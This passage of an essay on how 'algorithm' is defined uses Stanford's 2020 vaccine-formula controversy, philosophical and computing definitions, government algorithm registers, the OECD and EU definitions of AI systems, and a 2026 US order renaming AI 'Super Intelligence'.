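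The points for age also involve a choice. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, explain that a hospital has to decide whether it mainly wants to prevent deaths or infections. Age matters more for the first and exposure for the second. Stanford's formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths, which was defensible but favoured older staff who were at home. Government Technology quotes the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson, who called the outcome of applying age priority to people chosen for their theoretical exposure "ludicrous".

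Stanford could easily have tested the formula first. Andrew Beam of Harvard told Ross and Brodwin that it could have emailed its staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, and then looked at who ranked highest. He thought the developers might have skipped this because they understood every factor in the formula and assumed it would produce the result they intended.

### What the manager's sentence meant

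Whether Morrison was right that the algorithm "didn't work" depends on what he meant by "algorithm". In the technical sense, nothing suggests that the formula failed, and it seems to have added up the points as written. As Beam put it, computers "do exactly what you tell them to do". The formula did fail to protect the staff at highest risk, but that is a criticism of the people who turned that aim into points.

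In the system sense, the algorithm includes those people and whoever looked at the list and approved it. Morrison's sentence is then an admission that Stanford's managers made a mistake. It works as an excuse only if the listener mixes the two senses and takes it to mean that a whole system failed, but one with no people in it. Gillespie, who thinks companies use the word as a shield, describes much the same use of it.

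The word also made the formula sound more advanced than it was. OneZero's *Black box algorithms shouldn't decide who gets a vaccine*, an opinion article, criticises Stanford for blaming "the complex algorithm" and says many people assumed it was AI. The formula used no machine learning. Karen Hao, who reported on it for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that it was not very complex, and that researchers had argued over whether to call it an algorithm, since it was just a set of rules turned into numbers.

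By the textbook definition, the formula is an algorithm, because it takes specified inputs, follows exact steps and ends with a score. It is a clearer example than most of those in the news. If specialists doubted that it was one, some of them may also have come to expect an algorithm to be complicated or learned from data.

### Would a shared definition have helped?

A shared definition would probably have changed little at Stanford, because the residents did not accept the excuse. The night before the protest, their chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders, saying that leaders were blaming an algorithm error they had found on the Tuesday and decided not to fix before the Friday. One neurology resident told the reporter that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times, so whoever approved the decisions was responsible, an argument that applies whether or not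 the formula met Knuth's criteria.

Secrecy did more to prolong the dispute. Michigan Public reports that Stanford had not answered a request to explain the process or the algorithm, and the staff learned about the factors from a leaked diagram and each other. The neurology resident also said that no chief resident or department head had taken part in the decision. Hao made a similar point, and added that staff had no way to report a problem once the formula was in use. Sending staff the formula's points a week earlier would have helped more than a definition.

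Stanford's leaders apologised on the day of the protest and took "complete responsibility". By Christmas Eve they had a new method that gave more weight to clinical exposure to Covid, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020). Many other hospitals had used a simpler rule from the start, usually based only on a person's department. Those rules were algorithms too, so being an algorithm does not explain why Stanford's went wrong. As Lum and Chowdhury point out, an algorithm's effects depend on the data and the setting. Points for age would have done less harm in a hospital whose older doctors still worked on the wards.

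The excuse also failed quickly because of who the victims were. The residents worked together and could see that only seven of them had been chosen. They knew which senior colleagues were at home, and they could embarrass the hospital in front of the cameras. A rejected loan applicant has none of these advantages and may have only the bank's word that "the algorithm" decided. A clear public understanding of the word would help the applicant more than the residents, because the applicant might then ask who set the threshold and which records the bank used, though the bank could still decline to answer.

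The American government's vaccine programme had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Marketplace, the health department and the company Palantir had built a software platform called Tiberius to calculate each state's weekly allocation of doses. Many states complained of getting fewer than they expected. The presenter, Molly Wood, said that nobody outside knew exactly which data went into the decisions, even though taxpayers were paying for them. Even a state official who knew exactly what an algorithm was would have needed those data to find out why a shipment was small.

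## Can public debate have a shared standard?

The residents at Stanford won their argument without agreeing on what an algorithm was. But people who write laws, school courses and news stories have to use some word and mean something by it. Before asking whether they could share a definition, it helps to know what would make one definition better than another.

### What a good definition has to do

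In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He judged the new concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases. Its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, by which he meant that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

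Carnap gave the example of fish. People once counted whales as fish, but zoologists stopped doing so. Their concept departs from the old one, but they can make far more generalizations about animals that breathe through gills than about everything that swims.

Knuth's definition of an algorithm does well on exactness and is fruitful for computer scientists, who can prove things about any procedure that qualifies, such as how long it takes. It does badly on similarity to newspaper usage, since it leaves out most of what newspapers mean by "TikTok's algorithm". The system sense is close to newspaper usage but inexact, because its supporters disagree on whether users are part of the system. Carnap's first criterion, similarity, relies on a term having one existing use, but "algorithm" has two.

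Fruitfulness also needs adjusting. For a loan applicant, a fruitful definition is one that leads to questions someone at the bank could answer, such as who set the threshold, rather than one that helps prove theorems.

In *L'algorithme* (2024), the computer scientist Emmanuel Beffara compares the definitions in research, textbooks, dictionaries and the press and concludes that the right one depends on what people want to do with it. The article deliberately doesn't settle on a single definition. A mathematician who wants to prove that no procedure can solve a certain problem needs a model of computation, such as the Turing machine. An engineer who wants to specify and check a method needs only unambiguous wording that somebody could, in principle, make precise enough for a machine. A teacher introducing programming needs a definition that covers data, information, problems and machines. For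 a general audience that wants computing to be less mysterious, Beffara considers exact definitions secondary and would rather suggest what kinds of question go with the idea of an algorithm.

One of Beffara's examples is Euclid's algorithm. The procedure starts with two whole numbers, a and b. As long as b is not zero, it subtracts b from a if a is at least as large as b, and otherwise swaps them. When b reaches zero, it returns a. Many textbook definitions require an algorithm to have a stated purpose, so under them this exact procedure becomes an algorithm only once somebody specifies that the answer should be the greatest common divisor.

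Including the purpose in the definition of an algorithm matters when something goes wrong. If a programmer tests whether a is larger than b, instead of at least as large, the two numbers eventually become equal and the program swaps them for ever. This is a fault because the procedure was supposed to find a divisor, whereas an autopilot's control loop is supposed to run for ever. Beffara notes that computer scientists might not all agree to make the purpose part of the algorithm, but people who complain about a feed or a vaccine formula nearly always object to its purpose or to how badly it served that purpose.

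Beffara is less convincing on how a definition would help citizens. Beffara blames a lack of scientific education for the press's picture of the algorithm as a mysterious brain that rules people's lives, and calls a correct definition indispensable for understanding the issues. But Beffara concedes in the conclusion that learning about algorithms may do little to help people use digital devices critically. The European survey also suggests that citizens may not need a definition, since many people who could not define an algorithm had sensible views on which decisions to leave to one.

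### One headline under three proposals

One headline that Beffara collected, from the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* in August 2023, translates as "Browsing Facebook without an algorithm and without toxic content". It concerned the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ordering content that does not rely on profiling, which means using data about people to infer things such as their interests. A computer scientist would object that Facebook could not show anyone anything without an algorithm. People have proposed at least three ways to deal with such sentences.

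The simplest way to give public debate a shared standard is to teach everyone one definition. In 2017 a working group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society of computer scientists, asked the society's other groups to help it prepare answers for journalists and policymakers. *Algorithms and Algorithmic Transparency* (2017), a post by ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence (SIGAI), published some of the suggested wording. The draft defines an algorithm as "a set of well-defined steps" for getting from input data to results, and compares it to a recipe that runs the same way each time.

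This definition is short, needs no mathematics, and would prevent a company that accepted it from using the word in a private sense. Under it, the headline becomes "Browsing Facebook with a different algorithm", because sorting posts by date is also a set of well-defined steps. The correction helps readers who might have thought the new feed had no rules, because they now know it has some and can ask what they are.

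The draft's comparison to a recipe is a problem, though, because Knuth and Hill both exclude recipes. Beffara also warns teachers not to take the comparison far, because ingredients are not data and it is hard to say what problem a recipe solves. The draft's phrase "the same way each time" is also close to the wording that probably misled the pupils in Landman and Kohn's study.

The draft's next answer, on whether anyone can explain algorithms, raises a more serious difficulty. It says that people cannot always interpret "machine learning and algorithmic models" because a model may draw on an enormous amount of data. That answer is about trained models, but the definition just before it was about steps, and anyone can list the steps of a trained model. The ACM group saw the problem and asked in what sense a neural network is algorithmic at all. It answered that training is algorithmic in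 the traditional sense, but that the choices with serious consequences for policy are which data to use, how to clean them, what to count as an error, and how to test the result. So the single definition covers the part that policymakers have least reason to argue about.

An official definition like this could even help people with something to hide. *the algorithm did it* (2021), a post on a programmer's blog, predicts that policymakers, including those who run the big technology companies, will always find a friendly computer scientist to testify that an algorithm is neutral because it is only a sequence of instructions. That testimony would be true under the ACM's wording, but it would leave out the data and the settings.

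The second proposal is to keep several meanings and say which one is in use. The media scholar Matzner (2018) makes this case in *The many meanings of “algorithm”*, subtitled “and why we should use them all”. Gillespie had already written that critics need not settle on one meaning, and that the technical one does not automatically take precedence, as long as they know which meanings are in use.

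Mathematics provides the best precedent. No real number has a square of −1, but a complex number does. People can keep using the word "number" for both because the adjective shows which kind they mean. Blass used the same comparison to explain why the meaning of "algorithm" keeps expanding.

Several people have proposed labels for the different senses of "algorithm". Hill distinguishes i-algorithms from j-algorithms, and *Occluded algorithms* contrasts a "structural programming" definition with a "systemic" one. But neither pair makes the headline true. It is false in the technical sense, as the ACM's wording showed, and in the system sense, because a Facebook feed sorted by date still depends on the company's goals, filters, moderators and servers. The newspaper used "algorithm" to mean personalised ranking, which is narrower than either sense. An accurate headline would have to be something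 like "Browsing Facebook without a personalising algorithm", in which "algorithm" adds little to "personalising".

Labels also work only if people keep using them. Mathematicians keep the word "real" because a proof that omits it may be wrong, but a headline writer can drop "personalising" to save space without anyone complaining.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more drastic approach to such disputes in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*, which is to continue without the disputed word. The name comes from a party game in which players describe a thing without using its usual words. Suppose two people argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Without the word "sound", one will say that the tree makes vibrations in the air, the other that nobody has the experience of hearing, and they will find that they agree.

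Without the word "algorithm", the headline could read "Facebook must offer a feed that does not depend on your profile". This is about as long as the original and easy to understand. It also leaves out toxic content. A feed sorted by date may also contain toxic content, so the original headline combined two promises that need separate evidence.

The same treatment can show that a disagreement is real. Another of Beffara's headlines, from *Ouest-France*, is about how conspiracy theories thrive thanks to the social networks' algorithm. If the writer replaced "thanks to the social networks' algorithm" with "because the networks favour posts that people react to", a company could reply that it had stopped doing this, or that conspiracy theories spread as fast in a feed sorted by date. Either reply would contradict the new wording but not the original.

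The main weakness of replacing "algorithm" with a more specific word is that writers often don't know which part of a system they mean. Outsiders could not have named X's ranking weights before the company published them. Writers can still name the company or describe what happened to users, and leave the cause open. A harder problem is that the replacement words may be disputed too. People who banned "algorithm" from an argument about hiring software would soon be arguing about "fair" and "decide". The method also suits conversation better than law, because two people can settle what they meant in a particular argument, but a legislature needs a term for systems nobody has seen yet.

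For news reports, naming the part seems the best of the three options. *the algorithm did it* reaches a similar compromise, that correcting everybody who uses the word broadly has little point, but noticing when somebody uses it to cover something up is worthwhile. Computer science teachers need a definition close to the ACM's, and scholars who read both literatures need labels. Beffara's argument gives reason to expect this division.

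### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, and they cannot avoid the word because officials have to know what to list.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a form in which public bodies describe a tool, its purpose, its data and the people who oversee it. It applies to tools that significantly influence a decision with an effect on the public, or that deal with the public directly. Because these conditions concern a tool's effects, a spreadsheet formula could meet them. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. That November the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the announcement, and departments published a batch of records the following month. A dispute over definitions does not explain the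 gap, because departments already had a workable description of what to register.

The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022. It defines an algorithm roughly as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when it calculates the answer to a question or problem. That would cover nearly every program, so officials sort entries into three levels of importance, with high-risk AI first, other algorithms that affect people second, and everything else last. New York's task force described a similar set of levels after it failed to agree on a definition. When the Dutch register opened, no law required agencies to use it, and like New York's annual list, it depended on each agency to report its own tools.

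Totals from such registers are hard to compare because it is unclear when two algorithms count as the same. One official might list a police face search as a single tool, while another lists its four procedures separately. A country that split up its systems this way would appear to use more algorithms than a neighbour that didn't, even if both had bought the same software.

### How governments came to share a definition of AI

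Governments have had more success defining "AI system". In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition in its AI principles. The US Congress wrote almost the same words into law soon afterwards. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that, given "human-defined objectives", can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

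The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act instead defined AI partly by a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. Richardson's objections to such lists apply to this one, which could also have covered a great deal of ordinary software. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition, and the EU adopted the new wording almost unchanged in the final Act of 2024. Humans no longer have to define the system's objectives, which can be explicit or implicit. The central condition is now that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.

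"Infers" is doing a lot of work there. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what it means, which do not bind the courts. They place outside the definition systems that only follow rules people wrote, and they describe several kinds of ordinary software that stay outside: basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple prediction such as using a past average, and some long-established optimisation methods. Applied to examples from earlier sections, the guidelines give roughly this:

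| Example | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-first feed | No | Sorting is basic data processing |
| Stanford's vaccine formula | No | People wrote all the rules |
| Chess program with hand-written scores | No | Classical heuristic |
| AlphaZero | Yes | It learned its scores by playing |
| Police face recognition model | Yes | It learned from photographs |
| Credit score fitted by logistic regression | Unclear | Learned, but by an old and simple method |

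The chess program is the Commission's example of a classical heuristic. Such a program could play better than any human and still not be an AI system under the European definition, because nothing in it came from data. All six examples are algorithms under the ACM's draft, so the European definition distinguishes among things that the ACM's wording treats alike.

Logistic regression is a standard way of fitting weights to past cases and turning a weighted sum into a probability. Banks have long used it for credit scores. One passage of the guidelines can be read as excluding such methods from the definition because, although they infer, they do not go beyond basic data processing. Yet the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. If that reading is correct, a bank could avoid the Act's duties by using an older method to refuse the same people. New York's hiring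 law has a similar weakness, because whether it covers the recruiter's formula depends on where the number 3 came from.

Governments still reached wide agreement on a definition of "AI system", which the people arguing about "algorithm" never managed. One reason is that companies sell the same software in many countries, and regulators wanted to be sure they were talking about the same products. Governments also defined "AI system" rather than "intelligence", so nobody had to settle whether machines think. Where they could not agree on an exact line, they chose words like "infers" and left the line to later guidance.

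The definition also had limited consequences. Calling a spam filter an AI system puts almost no duties on its maker under the EU Act, because most duties depend on what the system is used for, such as hiring, lending or policing. The serious disagreements therefore moved to the list of uses. New York's task force, by contrast, had tried to use one definition to settle both which systems qualified and which ones mattered.

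The agreement has started to weaken slightly, because the US statute still uses the OECD's old wording, which includes "human-defined objectives", while Europe uses the new wording.

### The same definition under a new name

In September 2026 the United States changed its official term for artificial intelligence but kept the definition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents.

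The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so it covers the same systems. An earlier order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) had defined "artificial intelligence" by the same paragraph of that statute. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that statutes keep the old term and that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language on a federal definition of super intelligence and on changes to laws that mention AI.

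The new term is hard to defend by Carnap's criteria. It is no more exact than the old one, since it has the same definition. It is less similar to existing use, because AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The toy spam filter with two weights would arguably count as Super Intelligence in a federal report, because it makes predictions for an objective that a person set. The new term is not simpler either. Dickey, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all.

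The White House argued that the new name better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, and Trump called it "a much more accurate term". The name might fairly describe the strongest systems of 2026, but it poorly describes the weaker systems the statute also covers. Experiments by Langer and colleagues suggest that renaming a system can change how people judge it in some settings, though they did not test this name change.

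Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use. A State Department page calls a programme the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence in its usual sense, so the abbreviation would mean one thing in Congress and another in the agencies.

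The president had said that people who still used the old term were "the enemy", and even his own departments did not use the new one consistently. The OECD had asked for much less. Only the people drafting laws and principles had to copy a paragraph, and nobody had to change how they talked. This also explains why newspapers did not adopt the OECD's definition, since reporters can write about AI without knowing whether logistic regression counts as inference.

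The press's use of "algorithm" also seems to have been unaffected. In 2017 the ACM's working group wanted to have its answers ready for the media. In 2021 Ceruzzi was asking fellow historians whether the *Washington Post*'s "giant algorithm" should bother them. By 2024 Beffara found that the press used the word very loosely, probably without a clear meaning for either writers or readers. The press also often confused it with "artificial intelligence", which it usually reduced to the latest well-known applications.

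Officials can enforce a definition because they can reject a form or fine a company. No one has that power over headlines, and readers would be right to object if someone did. But an editor can ask a reporter which part of the system a sentence is about and, if the reporter doesn't know, replace "the algorithm" with the company's name.
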